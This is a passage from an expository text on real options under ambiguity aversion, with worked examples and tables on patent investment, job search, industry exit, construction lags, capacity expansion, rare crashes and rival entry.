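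| κ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lowest drift | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Value of a factory in use | 125.00 | 125.00 | 83.33 |
| Net gain from investing at once | 25.00 | 25.00 | −16.67 |
| Option value | 35.40 | 43.54 | 6.68 |
| Value of waiting | 10.40 | 18.54 | 23.35 |
| α | 2.236 | 1.794 | 3.449 |
| Threshold of project value | 180.9 | 225.9 | 140.8 |
| Threshold of current profit | 14.5 | 18.1 | 16.9 |

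More risk leaves the value of a factory and the net gain from investing at once unchanged, but it raises the option value, the value of waiting and both thresholds. More ambiguity cuts the factory's value by a third and the option value by about four fifths. The option is worth less partly because the project is further below the point where the firm would invest, which alone would cut the option value from 35.40 to about 14.3 if α stayed the same. The firm also expects the project's value to grow more slowly, which raises α and lowers the option value to 6.68.

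The value of waiting nevertheless rises from 10.40 to 23.35. The loss from building at once, which the firm could also avoid by never building, accounts for 16.67 of the 23.35. But the value of waiting rises even where building at once is profitable in both cases. At a current profit of 14, for example, building at once yields a net gain of 75 in the base case and 16.7 under ambiguity, while the value of waiting rises from 0.1 to 4.7.

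### Why the two thresholds move apart

Ambiguity lowers the threshold of project value, W, from 180.9 to 140.8 but raises the threshold of current profit from 14.5 to 16.9. Trojanowska and Kort separate two effects. Ambiguity makes the option to invest less valuable, so the firm gives up less by investing and accepts a project worth 22 per cent less. Ambiguity also lowers the value of the profits themselves, so reaching a given W takes a profit of 12 per cent of W instead of 8 per cent, an increase of half. Together, the two effects raise the profit threshold by 17 per cent (1.5 × 0.78 = 1.17). Trojanowska and Kort show that for a project that lasts for ever, the second effect always outweighs the first.

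The fall in the threshold of project value is an instance of a more general result. *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems* (2019) proves that more ambiguity can only shrink the set of situations in which waiting is optimal, if ambiguity doesn't change the payoff from stopping. A larger set of priors cannot raise a worst-case value, so V falls or stays the same while the payoff stays fixed. If waiting is better than stopping with the larger set, it must also be better with the smaller one. For the patent, this reasoning applies at a given W, where W − I is fixed, but not at a given profit, where more ambiguity also lowers the payoff from building.

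One can see the rise in the threshold of current profit directly by multiplying W* by ρ − μ + κσ and using the quadratic equation that defines α. The result is

π* = (ρ + ½σ²α)I.

Ambiguity raises α, which reduces W* = αI/(α − 1) but increases π* = ρI + ½σ²αI. The term ρI is a year's interest on the cost, here 10. The term ½σ²αI is the premium the firm demands on top of that interest, and it rises from 4.5 in the base case to 6.9 under ambiguity.

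An equivalent rule makes the premium easier to understand. The firm assumes the lowest drift and replaces the profit at each future date with the lowest profit reached between now and then. It should build when the expected discounted sum of these lows first equals the cost. In the base case, that happens when current profit is 14.5. Later rises in profit don't change the lowest profit so far, so they don't add to the sum, just as the boom profit didn't affect the two-period comparison. Greater volatility or a lower drift makes the lows deeper, so profit has to start higher before the sum reaches the cost of 100. Ferrari and colleagues' formula for the firm's capacity has the same structure.

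The value of a factory in use, by contrast, includes the rises as well as the falls. When the firm builds, the ratio of W* to I equals the ratio of expected discounted profits to expected discounted lows, which is 1.81 in the base case. Greater volatility deepens the lows but leaves expected profits unchanged, so the ratio rises to 2.26. Ambiguity lowers the drift, which reduces the profits more than the lows, so the ratio falls to 1.41.

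### What "the value of waiting" refers to

Economists using almost the same equations describe ambiguity's effect on the value of waiting in opposite ways. Trojanowska and Kort write that ambiguity reduces this value. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, writes that ambiguity aversion does the same in a model with a lump-sum payoff. Nishimura and Ozaki conclude that ambiguity increases the value of waiting.

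Ambiguity lowers both the option value and the project value at which the firm invests, so by either measure it reduces the value of holding on. But it raises the current profit the firm requires before investing, which delays the patent's use. The value of waiting, defined as the option value minus the net gain from investing at once, can rise or fall depending on what the comparison holds fixed. Ambiguity raises it from 10.40 to 23.35 at a current profit of 10, but lowers it from 10.40 to 2.06 at a project value of 125. However, a firm with a κ of 0.2 values a factory at 125 only when profit is 15, so the comparison at equal project values gives the ambiguity-averse firm 50% more profit.

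To find out whether ambiguity delays the use of a patent, one should compare the two firms at the same current profit. Both firms can observe that profit, whereas the project value W depends on each firm's beliefs about the future. The current-profit threshold therefore determines which firm builds first, and the firm that faces ambiguity builds later. The project-value threshold would be the right guide if the payoff were a lump sum that did not depend on anyone's beliefs.

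The delay can be long. If the reference distribution is correct and current profit is 10, a firm that trusts this distribution has an even chance of building within about seven and a half years, while a firm with a κ of 0.2 has an even chance of building within about 15. Under its worst-case prior, the second firm has a 35 per cent chance of ever building. Trojanowska and Kort show that this chance is below one whenever κ is greater than (μ − ½σ²)/σ. With these parameters that threshold is zero, so under any ambiguity the firm plans for the possibility of never using its patent.

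### Volatility when κ is positive

Nishimura and Ozaki's result that risk makes the patent more valuable applies to a firm that faces no ambiguity. When κ is positive, greater volatility also lowers the worst-case drift, μ − κσ, so the value of a factory in use depends on volatility even though the firm is risk-neutral. The next table shows the result at a current profit of 10, with the same ρ, μ and I as before.

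| κ | Option value, σ = 0.1 | Option value, σ = 0.2 | Option value, σ = 0.3 | Threshold of current profit, σ = 0.1 | Threshold of current profit, σ = 0.2 | Threshold of current profit, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 43.5 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 22.2 |

Without ambiguity, the option value rises by more than half as σ goes from 0.1 to 0.3. With a κ of 0.1 it hardly changes, and with a κ of 0.2 it falls. The familiar claim that volatility makes options more valuable can therefore fail even under moderate ambiguity. The threshold of current profit, however, rises with volatility in every row, because larger fluctuations and lower drift both make the low points of profit lower, which raises the threshold.

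The two effects push the threshold of project value in opposite directions. Delaney shows that greater volatility raises this threshold only if σ(α − 1) is greater than κ. This condition holds when κ is zero, since α is greater than 1, but it can fail when volatility is low and ambiguity is high. Delaney illustrates it with ρ = 0.2, μ = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and a cost of 100. The threshold is then 144 when σ is 0.1, 137 when σ is 0.2 and 141 when σ is 0.3. For a patent with the same parameters, the threshold of current profit would rise from 21.6 to 27.4 to 35.4 at the same three values of σ.

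Another way to see the loss of value is through the return that the firm requires. Trojanowska and Kort show that a firm could trust the reference distribution and still make the same decisions, if it discounted the future with a random factor S that follows

dS = −ρS dt − κS dB.

This factor tends to be low when profit is high, so the firm gives less weight to good times. In effect, it requires an extra return of κσ a year on the factory's profits, but not on the known cost of building it. With a κ of 0.2, the extra return is 4 percentage points when σ is 0.2 and 6 when σ is 0.3. McDonald and Siegel similarly warned that volatility can raise the required return. Someone who saw only the firm's decisions about this patent could not tell whether it disliked ambiguity or risk.

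Whether κ should stay fixed when volatility changes depends on the source of the doubt about the drift. If the firm has estimated the drift from past data, the standard error of the estimate grows in proportion to σ, so it makes sense to hold κ fixed. If the doubt has another source, such as a law that parliament might pass, there is no reason for it to grow with volatility, so it makes sense to hold κσ fixed and let κ fall as σ rises. With κσ fixed at 0.04, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the option value from 6.7 to 12.8, so higher volatility once more makes the patent worth more.

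## When does ambiguity make people act sooner?

Ambiguity can make people act sooner when an irreversible step frees them from odds they don't know. A worker who takes a permanent job at a fixed wage no longer has to care about the odds of a better offer, and an owner who sells a business for cash no longer has to care about its prospects. Nishimura and Ozaki studied the worker's case before they turned to patents, and found that ambiguity makes the worker accept a job sooner. The firm with a patent waits longer under ambiguity because building a factory commits it to profits whose odds it doesn't know.

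### Looking for a job

They first reported the result in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001) and published it in the *Journal of Economic Theory* as *Search and Knightian uncertainty* (2004). Alvarez and Christensen credit the 2004 article as the first study of how ambiguity affects the timing of a decision.

Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, set out a simple version. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer w in each period. If she accepts, she earns that wage for ever. If she rejects it, she loses that offer, gets unemployment pay c for the period and receives a new offer in the next one. The offers are independent draws from the same distribution. Her best rule is to accept the first offer that reaches a threshold R, which economists call the reservation wage. At an offer of exactly R, accepting and rejecting are worth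 the same:

R / (1 − β) = c + β / (1 − β) × E[max(w, R)],

where β is the discount factor. Rearranging gives

R − c = β / (1 − β) × E[max(w − R, 0)].

The left side is what she gives up by turning down R for one period. The right side is the present value of the permanent improvement she can expect from the next offer.

Now suppose she trusts this distribution only up to an epsilon-contamination. The worst possibility is that the next offer is too low to accept, which leaves her where she was, still searching. Ambiguity therefore removes a fraction ε of the expected improvement:

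R − c = β(1 − ε) / (1 − β) × E[max(w − R, 0)].

The worker's gain from accepting R hasn't changed, since the wage is fixed, but another search is worth less to her, so her reservation wage must fall.

For example, suppose wage offers are spread evenly between $500 and $1,500 a period, unemployment pay is $600, and the discount factor is 0.9. A worker who knows this distribution rejects any offer below $1,150. Ambiguity with an ε of 0.2 lowers that minimum to $1,120, whereas more risk raises it. If offers were spread evenly between $300 and $1,700, with the same $1,000 average, a worker who knew the distribution would reject any offer below $1,250, for the same reason that risk makes a firm wait.

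Nishimura and Ozaki describe the worker's beliefs by a capacity, which resembles a probability except that the weights on an event and its opposite need not sum to one. With an ε of 0.2, an event and its opposite that each have a reference probability of 0.5 both get a weight of 0.4. The capacities in their model lead to the same choices as the maxmin rule with a suitable set of priors. In *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty*, Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2011) found that laboratory subjects also lowered their demands when they did not know the distribution of offers.

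Miao and Wang suggest that the result could explain why workers accept low wages in recessions. If recessions only made wage offers riskier, the standard model would predict that workers hold out for higher wages, whereas workers who become less sure of the odds should accept lower ones. But recessions also make good offers rarer, which lowers the reservation wage even of a worker who knows the odds exactly, so low wages in recessions are weak evidence of ambiguity aversion.

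### A project in three periods

An investment can resemble a job offer. In Miao and Wang's example, a risk-neutral investor with a discount factor of 0.2 can pay 145 for a project worth 100 today. The project's value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods. When she invests, she receives that value as a lump sum.

Suppose first that she knows a rise and a fall are equally likely. In the last period, she invests only if the value has risen twice, to 225, which gives her a gain of 80. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so she could invest for a gain of 5. Waiting for the last period is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so she waits. At the start, investing would lose 45, while the opportunity is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. (Miao and Wang give the net present value of investing at the start as −21, but this figure counts the project's values in all three periods as if they were profits.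 The rest of their example treats the value as a single payment.)

Now suppose she thinks the probability of a rise is either 1/2 or 1/4. After one rise, waiting is worth 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, because in the worst case a second rise has probability 1/4. Investing immediately still yields 5, so she invests a period earlier than before. At the start, the opportunity is worth 0.25 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.25, less than a third of its former value.

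The change of plan depends on heavy discounting. A discount factor of 0.2 corresponds to an interest rate of 400 per cent per period. With a factor of 0.9, waiting after one rise would still be worth 18 in the worst case, and both investors would wait.

This result also depends on the investor knowing exactly what she will receive. Suppose she suspects that the project might be worth 1 per cent less than it seems, whenever she buys it. After one rise, investing is then worth 148.5 − 145 = 3.5. Waiting is worth 0.25 × 0.2 × (222.75 − 145) = 3.9, so she goes back to waiting. Her doubt lowers the value of investing now by 1.5 but the value of waiting by only about 0.1, because she may never invest, and if she does, the loss comes later and she discounts it heavily.

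### What acting and waiting each lose

Miao and Wang's general model separates the two kinds of doubt. Let x be the current state of affairs, such as a price or a wage offer. The termination payoff Ω(x) is what the person gets by acting now. The continuation payoff is what she gets by waiting one period and then choosing again. The option value V is the larger of the two:

V(x) = max{Ω(x), π(x) + β · min E[V(x′)]},

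where π(x) is anything she receives while waiting, such as unemployment pay, x′ is the state in the next period, and the minimum is over her one-step-ahead probabilities.

At the threshold, the termination payoff from acting equals the continuation payoff from waiting. If the set of probabilities grows, someone at the old threshold will prefer the option whose payoff falls less. Ambiguity therefore hastens the decision if it lowers the continuation payoff more, and delays it if it lowers the termination payoff more.

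In the January 2004 version of their paper, Miao and Wang assumed that acting always ends the uncertainty, so the termination payoff doesn't change. They concluded that an ambiguity-averse person always acts sooner. By October, they had added doubt about the termination payoff and dropped the general claim. Their published 2011 article keeps the revised conclusion that whether ambiguity aversion makes people act sooner or later depends on the relative ambiguity of the two payoffs.

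One of the added results covers a termination payoff that does not depend on x but whose distribution is ambiguous. If that ambiguity increases while the ambiguity about waiting stays the same, the person acts later. Suppose the worst-case expected payoff falls by $1. Acting now is then worth $1 less, while waiting is worth at most β dollars less, because the person who waits will collect the payoff at least one period later and may never collect it. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive relative to acting now.

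When the same ambiguity affects both payoffs, there is no general result on whether it makes people act sooner or later. A firm whose investment brings in profits over many years is usually in this position, because ambiguity about future profits affects both the value of the finished project and the value of the opportunity to invest. Determining the direction of the effect requires specifying the set of priors.

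### Lump sums and flows of profit

Miao and Wang model ambiguity with epsilon-contamination. In every period, x is an independent draw from a reference distribution whose lowest value is a. The investor doubts this distribution to degree ε, separately in each period.

Consider a lump-sum payoff first. The investor can pay I at any time and receive x, the project's current value. Because the draws are independent, waiting is worth the same amount K whatever today's x is. At the threshold of project value x*, investing and waiting are equally good, so K = x* − I. In the next period she will have K if x is below the threshold and K + (x − x*) if it is above. The lowest of these outcomes is K, so under the worst-case prior

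K = β{(1 − ε)(K + E[max(x − x*, 0)]) + εK}.

Collecting the terms in K and replacing K with x* − I gives

x* − I = β(1 − ε) / (1 − β) × E[max(x − x*, 0)].

This is the job-search equation with the cost of the project in place of unemployment pay. As ε rises, the right side shrinks and the threshold falls.

With a flow payoff, x is the current profit, and an investor who pays I receives this profit and all later ones. She expects each later profit to be (1 − ε)E[x] + εa in the worst case. Investing at a current profit of x is then worth

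x + β / (1 − β) × ((1 − ε)E[x] + εa) − I.

The derivation runs as before, with this expression in place of x − I, and gives

x* + β / (1 − β) × ((1 − ε)E[x] + εa) − I = β(1 − ε) / (1 − β) × E[max(x − x*, 0)],

where x* is now a threshold of current profit. Raising ε lowers both sides. The left side falls in proportion to E[x] − a, the average distance of profit above its lowest level. The right side falls in proportion to the average distance above the threshold, with a zero for every profit below it. The first average is always at least as large, so the left side falls more, and the threshold has to rise to restore equality.

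Suppose the reference distribution is uniform from 0 to 200 and the discount factor is 0.9. The lump-sum project costs 100, and the project with a flow of profit costs 1,000. Without ambiguity, the flow project's later profits are worth 900, so at any x both investors would gain x − 100 by investing, and they have the same threshold.

| ε | Threshold of project value, lump-sum payoff | Threshold of current profit, flow payoff |
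|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151.9 | 151.9 |
| 0.05 | 151.1 | 167.5 |
| 0.10 | 150.2 | 191.5 |
| 0.50 | 140.2 | never invests |
| 1 | 100.0 | never invests |

An ε of 0.05 reduces the worst-case value of later profits from 900 to 855. For the investor who would receive those profits, this is like a cost increase of 45. At the old threshold, the value of investing falls by 45 and the value of waiting falls by 29.4, so she now prefers to wait. For the investor who would receive a lump sum, the value of investing at the old threshold doesn't change and the value of waiting falls by 0.8, so she now prefers to invest. If the reference distribution is correct, the lump-sum investor needs an average of 4.1 draws to find an acceptable project instead of 4.2, while the other investor needs 6.2.

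Ambiguity delays an investor buying a flow of profit much more than it speeds up one waiting for a lump sum, because their possible losses differ. The investor who is waiting can always decline a bad draw, so ambiguity can take away only part of the improvement she hopes for. Once someone has bought a flow of profit, she can't decline bad draws, and the worst case affects every later period. The size of the delay depends on how low profits could go. Here the lowest profit is zero, and once ε exceeds 1/9, no current profit is high enough to make up for the worst-case loss on later profits. If profits never fell below 80, the same ε of 0.05 would reduce the value of later profits with a mean of 100 by only 9 instead of 45.

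Investors with similar projects can receive different forms of payoff. A developer who has agreed a price with a buyer will receive a lump sum on completion, while one who plans to let the building will receive rents for decades. If both doubt the odds in the property market equally, the first has a reason to build sooner and the second a reason to build later.

The distinction also matters for explaining why firms require high returns before they invest. Miao and Wang cite Lawrence Summers's finding that these returns ranged from 8 to 30 per cent, with a median of 15, well above the usual estimates of the cost of capital. Risk can explain part of the gap because it makes waiting more valuable. Ambiguity about a lump-sum payoff would narrow the gap, so only ambiguity about what comes after the investment could help to explain it.

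### Extreme ambiguity

When ε reaches 1, the investor treats every distribution between the lowest and highest outcomes as plausible, and the right side of both threshold equations is zero. Waiting for a lump sum then adds no value, because in the worst case no better project ever comes along. She invests as soon as the project's value covers its cost of 100. This is the ordinary net-present-value rule, which real options theory corrects but which is optimal for an investor who dislikes ambiguity enough.

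With a flow payoff, the premium for waiting disappears too, but the investor computes the net present value as if every later profit were as low as possible. The threshold satisfies

x* + βa / (1 − β) = I.

If profits could be as low as 95, for instance, she would value later profits at 855 and invest once current profit reached 145, provided that it can rise that high. An investor who used the net-present-value rule and expected later profits to average 100 would invest once current profit reached 100. Someone who saw only that the first investor waited for 145 might think she was using real-options reasoning, although she places no value on waiting itself.

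The patent has the same limit. As κ grows without bound, the project value at which the firm builds falls towards the cost of the factory. But the firm also values any given profit less and less, so the current profit it needs before building rises without bound. A firm with extreme ambiguity aversion would therefore follow the net-present-value rule but never see a profit high enough to build.

### Leaving an industry

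A firm that can close down also has an option, and closing uses it up. It may sensibly run at a loss for a time, because business might improve and it couldn't easily reopen. In the standard model, greater risk makes the firm stay open longer, just as it makes an investor wait longer to invest.

In Miao and Wang's version, the firm earns revenue x in each period and pays a running cost k. If it leaves, it receives an outside value γ, which could be the resale price of its equipment or the profit from another line of business. It leaves when revenue falls below a threshold x*, so here a higher threshold means an earlier exit. If the firm knows γ but doubts the distribution of revenue to the degree ε, the threshold satisfies

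x* − k + β(1 − ε) × E[max(x − x*, 0)] = (1 − β)γ.

The left side is the current profit plus the chance of a better one next period, which the firm gets by staying. The right side is one period's return on the outside value, which the firm gives up by staying. Ambiguity about revenue reduces the value of that chance, so the firm needs a higher current revenue to stay, and it leaves sooner.

If the firm also doubts the outside value, the worst-case expectation of γ replaces γ on the right side. Let η be the degree of this doubt, again modelled as epsilon-contamination. A higher η lowers the right side, so the firm stays at some revenues that would otherwise make it leave. When the firm has both doubts, either can have the larger effect. The next table gives the thresholds for a firm with revenue uniformly distributed from 0 to 200, a running cost of 50 and a discount factor of 0.9. The outside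 value has a reference mean of 500 and cannot be below 250.

| Ambiguity about revenue, ε | Ambiguity about outside value, η | Revenue below which the firm leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 69.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 29.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 59.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 40.9 |

A firm that is equally unsure about its own industry and about what its assets would fetch elsewhere leaves earlier than a firm without ambiguity. It leaves later if it knows its own industry fairly well but has only a vague idea of what the assets would fetch. If ε were 1 and η were zero, the threshold would be 100, and the firm would stay only while its current profit covered the return on the outside value.

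Miao and Wang suggest that doubt about demand might explain why many information technology firms closed quickly in the early 2000s, when under the standard model they would have waited for a recovery. They suggest that ambiguity might also explain why corporate default is more common in recessions. In their model, shareholders who stop paying a company's creditors lose the company and receive nothing. Because that outcome is certain, ambiguity can only make them default sooner. Miao and Wang do not test either suggestion, and falling demand could produce both patterns without any change in ambiguity.

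Ambiguity aversion also makes an owner divest sooner in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024), which models an asset with several possible growth rates. A more ambiguity-averse owner puts more weight on the low-growth scenarios and exits while the asset's value is still higher. In the paper's calculations, the opportunity to divest loses value as volatility rises, at every degree of ambiguity aversion, because higher volatility increases uncertainty about the scenarios.

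### The job and the patent

Ozaki explains his two results by saying that accepting a job lets a worker avoid uncertainty, while exercising an option makes its owner face it. The explanation appears in *Knightian uncertainty and macroeconomics*, a project record in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants. The patent fits this description. At a current profit of 14.5, a firm that trusts its probabilities values building and waiting equally, at 80.9. With a κ of 0.2 and the same profit, the value of building falls to 20.6, while the value of waiting falls less, to 23.9.

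Ozaki's explanation can mislead as a general guide, however, because a step that exposes a person to new ambiguity doesn't always become less attractive than waiting. Suppose jobs are no longer permanent, and a worker who loses one goes back to searching. With the wage offers from the earlier example and a known 5 per cent chance of losing the job in each period, her reservation wage is $1,099. If she thinks the chance could be anything from 5 to 10 per cent, her reservation wage drops to $1,060. Taking a job exposes her to an ambiguity that she doesn't face while unemployed, yet she takes one sooner. At the reservation wage she is indifferent between working and searching, so she loses little if she is sent back to search. The ambiguity mainly makes the much better jobs she hoped to find less valuable, because they might not last.

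Doubt about pay has the opposite effect. If jobs are permanent again, but the worker fears that any employer might pay as little as 90 per cent of the wage it offers, her reservation wage rises from $1,150 to $1,167. Lower pay would reduce the value of every job in proportion but leave her unemployment pay unchanged, so the doubt lowers the value of staying unemployed by less than the value of accepting a job at the old threshold.

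## Which features of a project change the result?

Under ambiguity, an investor waits longer to buy a flow of profit that lasts forever, but takes a lump sum sooner. Few real projects match either case. Machines wear out, mines take years to open, firms expand in stages, markets crash and rivals enter. These features change how much ambiguity the investor takes on by acting, and some reverse the usual result. The calculations below use the patent's numbers (ρ = 0.10, μ = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and I = 100) unless otherwise stated.

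### Projects that wear out

Trojanowska and Kort study a factory that earns profits for only T years, although the option to build it never expires. The lowest drift is still the worst case, and a factory in use is worth

W = π(1 − e^(−δT)) / δ, with δ = ρ − μ + κσ.

The factory's life doesn't affect α, so the threshold project value is the same as for a factory that lasts forever. But a short-lived factory needs a higher profit to reach it.

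| Life of the factory | Threshold of current profit, κ = 0 | Threshold of current profit, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| 10 years | 26.3 | 24.2 |
| 15 years | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| 20 years | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| For ever | 14.5 | 16.9 |

If the factory lasts less than about 17 years, a firm that faces ambiguity builds earlier than one that does not. The firm is unsure how fast profit will grow, and slower growth does little harm over a short life. At a given current profit, ambiguity reduces the value of a five-year factory by 9 per cent and that of a perpetual one by a third. In both cases it lowers the project value at which the firm invests by 22 per cent, because the option to invest never expires.

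Trojanowska and Kort derive the exact condition. A little more ambiguity lowers the threshold of current profit when

½σ²(α − 1) / [σ²(α − ½) + μ − κσ] < δT / (e^(δT) − 1).

The left side always lies between 0 and 1. The right side is close to 1 for a very short project life and approaches 0 as the life grows. So ambiguity hastens investment if the project is short-lived enough, whatever the values of the other parameters.

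The amount of ambiguity, κ, also matters. In Trojanowska and Kort's example of a 15-year project with a discount rate of 0.2 and a drift of 0.1, the current profit threshold for investing is 30.2 without ambiguity. It falls to 27.9 when κ is 0.3 and rises to 35.1 when κ is 1.

They also find that, under each firm's own beliefs, ambiguity makes investment more likely in the short run and less likely in the long run. If profit starts at 20 in their example, the chance of investing within a year is 8 per cent without ambiguity and 11 per cent with a κ of 0.3. Within five years, it is 67 per cent without ambiguity and 53 per cent with it. The figures for the firm facing ambiguity use its worst-case prior. If the reference distribution is correct, that firm has a 75 per cent chance of investing within five years. On any given path of profit, it never invests later than the other firm, because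 it invests when profit reaches 27.9 and the other firm waits for 30.2.

### Projects that take time to complete

Delaney returns to the lump-sum payoff but adds a lag of L years between the decision and the payoff. The investor commits now, and on completion she pays the cost and receives whatever the project is then worth. The threshold of project value at the time of the decision is

W* = αI / (α − 1) × e^((κσ − μ)L).

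| Lag | Threshold of project value, κ = 0 | Threshold of project value, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180.9 | 140.8 |
| 5 years | 163.7 | 155.6 |
| 10 years | 148.1 | 172.0 |

An investor who trusts her probabilities commits earlier when there is a lag between commitment and completion, because she expects the project to gain 2 per cent a year in the meantime. For an ambiguity-averse investor with a κ of 0.2, the worst case is a loss of 2 per cent a year, so she wants a higher value before committing. Once the lag exceeds about six years, ambiguity delays the decision, contrary to the usual lump-sum result. This is because the unknown odds still affect what she will receive after she commits, when she can no longer respond to them.

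If the investor paid the cost when she committed, both thresholds would be higher by the same proportion, and the lag at which ambiguity starts to delay her would not change.

Delaney proves that for any lag, enough ambiguity raises the threshold above its level with neither lag nor ambiguity. With her discount rate of 0.2 and drift of 0.1, that level is 234.8. A five-year lag lowers the threshold to 142.4. Adding ambiguity of κ = 0.3 lowers it to 130.0, but κ = 1.5 raises it to 296.9. A κ of 1.5 is extreme, since it matches the standard error of a drift estimated from about five months of data. A threshold above the original level is more plausible for long lags, where moderate ambiguity is enough to produce it.

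A lag also gives volatility a second way to affect the threshold, because higher volatility lowers the project's worst-case growth before completion. Delaney concludes that this effect dominates when there is a lag. This holds in her low-volatility example with a five-year lag, where raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2, with a κ of 0.5, raises the threshold from 112 to 137. But with a six-month lag, the same change lowers it from 141 to 137.

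### Adding capacity in stages

The firm in Ferrari and colleagues' model can add capacity bit by bit, unlike the patent holder, who makes a single all-or-nothing decision. Suppose yearly profit is 2√(xc), where c is capacity and x is an index of economic conditions that follows a geometric Brownian motion, and each unit of capacity costs 1. An extra unit then adds √(x/c) to yearly profit. If the firm could resell capacity at cost, it would expand until an extra unit added only 0.10 to yearly profit, which is the 10 per cent interest on its cost, so its capacity would be 100x.

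When the firm can't resell capacity, it expands only if an extra unit would earn at least 12.2 per cent, so it starts with a capacity of 66.8x. A κ of 0.1 raises the required return to 12.8 per cent and lowers the starting capacity to 61.1x.

The effect goes in the same direction as for the patent because the firm can evaluate each unit of capacity as a separate small patent. Whenever conditions reach a new high, the firm adds capacity, which pushes the profit from an extra unit back down. An extra unit therefore never earns more than it did when the firm bought it, so only the later lows matter, as with the patent.

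Even under ambiguity, this firm always builds some capacity at once, because the first units are so profitable. Data on the date of a firm's first investment, without its size, would therefore not show the effect. *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025) applies gradual adjustment to inventories, but lets the firm learn and weigh its priors instead of using only the worst one.

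### Rare crashes

Under kappa-ignorance, a firm doubts only the drift of a process without jumps. *Real options under ambiguity with rare events*, which Chevalier-Roignant, Trigeorgis and colleagues presented at a 2023 real options conference, adds occasional downward jumps in the project's value, such as in a market crash. The firm may be unsure how often these jumps happen.

Suppose each crash halves the project's value, and the reference frequency λ is 0.1 a year, or one crash in ten years. Growth between crashes is fast enough to keep average growth at 2 per cent under the reference distribution, so adding the crashes is a mean-preserving spread. If λ′ is the highest frequency that the firm considers plausible, the threshold of project value is still αI/(α − 1), but α now solves

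½σ²α(α − 1) + (μ + 0.5λ)α − λ′(1 − 0.5^α) = ρ.

The table gives this threshold for a lump-sum payoff, and the threshold of current profit for a perpetual profit flow subject to the same crashes. The firm has doubts only about the frequency of crashes.

| Yearly frequency of crashes | Threshold of project value, lump-sum payoff | Threshold of current profit, flow payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes | 180.9 | 14.5 |
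| Known to be 10 per cent | 204.7 | 16.4 |
| Between 8 and 12 per cent | 191.8 | 17.3 |
| Between 5 and 15 per cent | 177.5 | 18.6 |

Crashes of known frequency raise both thresholds, as any added risk would. With a lump-sum payoff, doubt about the frequency lowers the threshold, because the investor is exposed to crashes only until she acts. If the doubt is large enough, she acts sooner than she would without crashes. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues prove both effects, the first for small jumps.

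The widest range in the table is plausible. An estimate of a 10 per cent yearly frequency has a standard error of 5 percentage points even after 40 years of data, and few markets stay the same for that long. Doubt about how often rare events occur is therefore at least as hard to remove as doubt about drift.

With a flow payoff, the firm remains exposed to crashes after it invests, so doubt about their frequency delays investment further. Cao, Duan and Liu (2025), in *Financing Innovation under Ambiguity*, reach the same conclusion in a richer model. Their entrepreneur can launch an innovation whose profits may jump up or down, but is unsure of the drift and of the frequency and size of the jumps. In the worst case, upward jumps are as rare and small as the set of priors allows, and downward jumps are as frequent and large as it allows.

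Cao and colleagues also let the entrepreneur borrow. Interest payments reduce tax, which makes the project more valuable and lowers the profit needed to justify launching it, though debt brings a risk of costly bankruptcy. Ambiguity still delays the launch, but by less than if the entrepreneur sold only shares. As ambiguity grows, the entrepreneur borrows less, and the profit needed for launch with debt moves closer to the profit needed without it. Debt still adds more to the project's value as ambiguity grows, because the launch would otherwise be much later.

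### A rival in the market

In every example so far, the worst case has been the lowest growth. Hellmann and Thijssen (2016), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, show that it may not be when a second firm can enter the market. In their main example, a firm that has invested earns 1.8x a year while it is alone and x once its rival has also invested, where x is the size of the market. Investing costs each firm 100, the discount rate is 0.1 and σ is 0.1. One firm trusts that the market will grow by 4 per cent a year. The other has a κ of 0.5, so it thinks growth could be anywhere from −1 to 9 per cent.

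If one of two firms has already invested, its rival will follow when x reaches 11.1, and the leader's profit will then drop by 44 per cent. Faster growth raises the leader's profit in the meantime but brings the rival in sooner. When the market is small, entry is a long way off, and the worst case is a growth rate of −1 per cent. Above an x of about 8.4, the threat of entry matters more, and the worst case is a growth rate of 9 per cent. The leader's worst-case value peaks there at about 116 and falls to 101 by the time the rival enters. After that, the leader faces no further threat of entry, so the worst case is −1 per cent again.

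Hellmann and Thijssen prove that the worst case switches like this whenever the proportional drop in profit exceeds 1/α, where α is calculated at the lowest drift. In the example 1/α is 0.16, so a drop much smaller than 44 per cent would be enough.

Hellmann and Thijssen show that the switch does not change the formula for the threshold at which an ambiguity-averse firm would invest if it could be sure of going first. That firm would invest when x reached 7.3, compared with 6.2 for a firm with no doubts. Both figures are below 8.4, so low growth is still the worst case, and the ambiguity-averse firm waits longer for the same reason as the patent owner.

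Neither firm can be sure of investing first, though, and this changes the timing much more. If neither faced ambiguity, each would try to invest before the other, and the first investment would come when x was about 4.3. When only one firm is ambiguity-averse, investing first is worth less to it, so it would invest later, and its rival can wait until just before that point. Once κ passes about 0.48, the rival can wait for its own preferred threshold of 6.2. One firm's ambiguity then delays its rival's investment and makes the rival better off, even though the rival faces no ambiguity.

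Ambiguity can also outweigh a cost advantage. In the standard model without ambiguity, the firm with the lower cost always invests first. At an ambiguity level of κ = 0.5, the ambiguity-averse firm still invests second when its rival's costs are up to about 35 per cent higher. If both firms face ambiguity and have equal costs, the one facing less ambiguity invests first.

In the paper's model, the firm knows its rival's costs and beliefs, so it knows exactly how large the market must be before the rival enters. A firm that was also unsure of its rival's costs would have another reason to regard the rival's early entry as the worst case.

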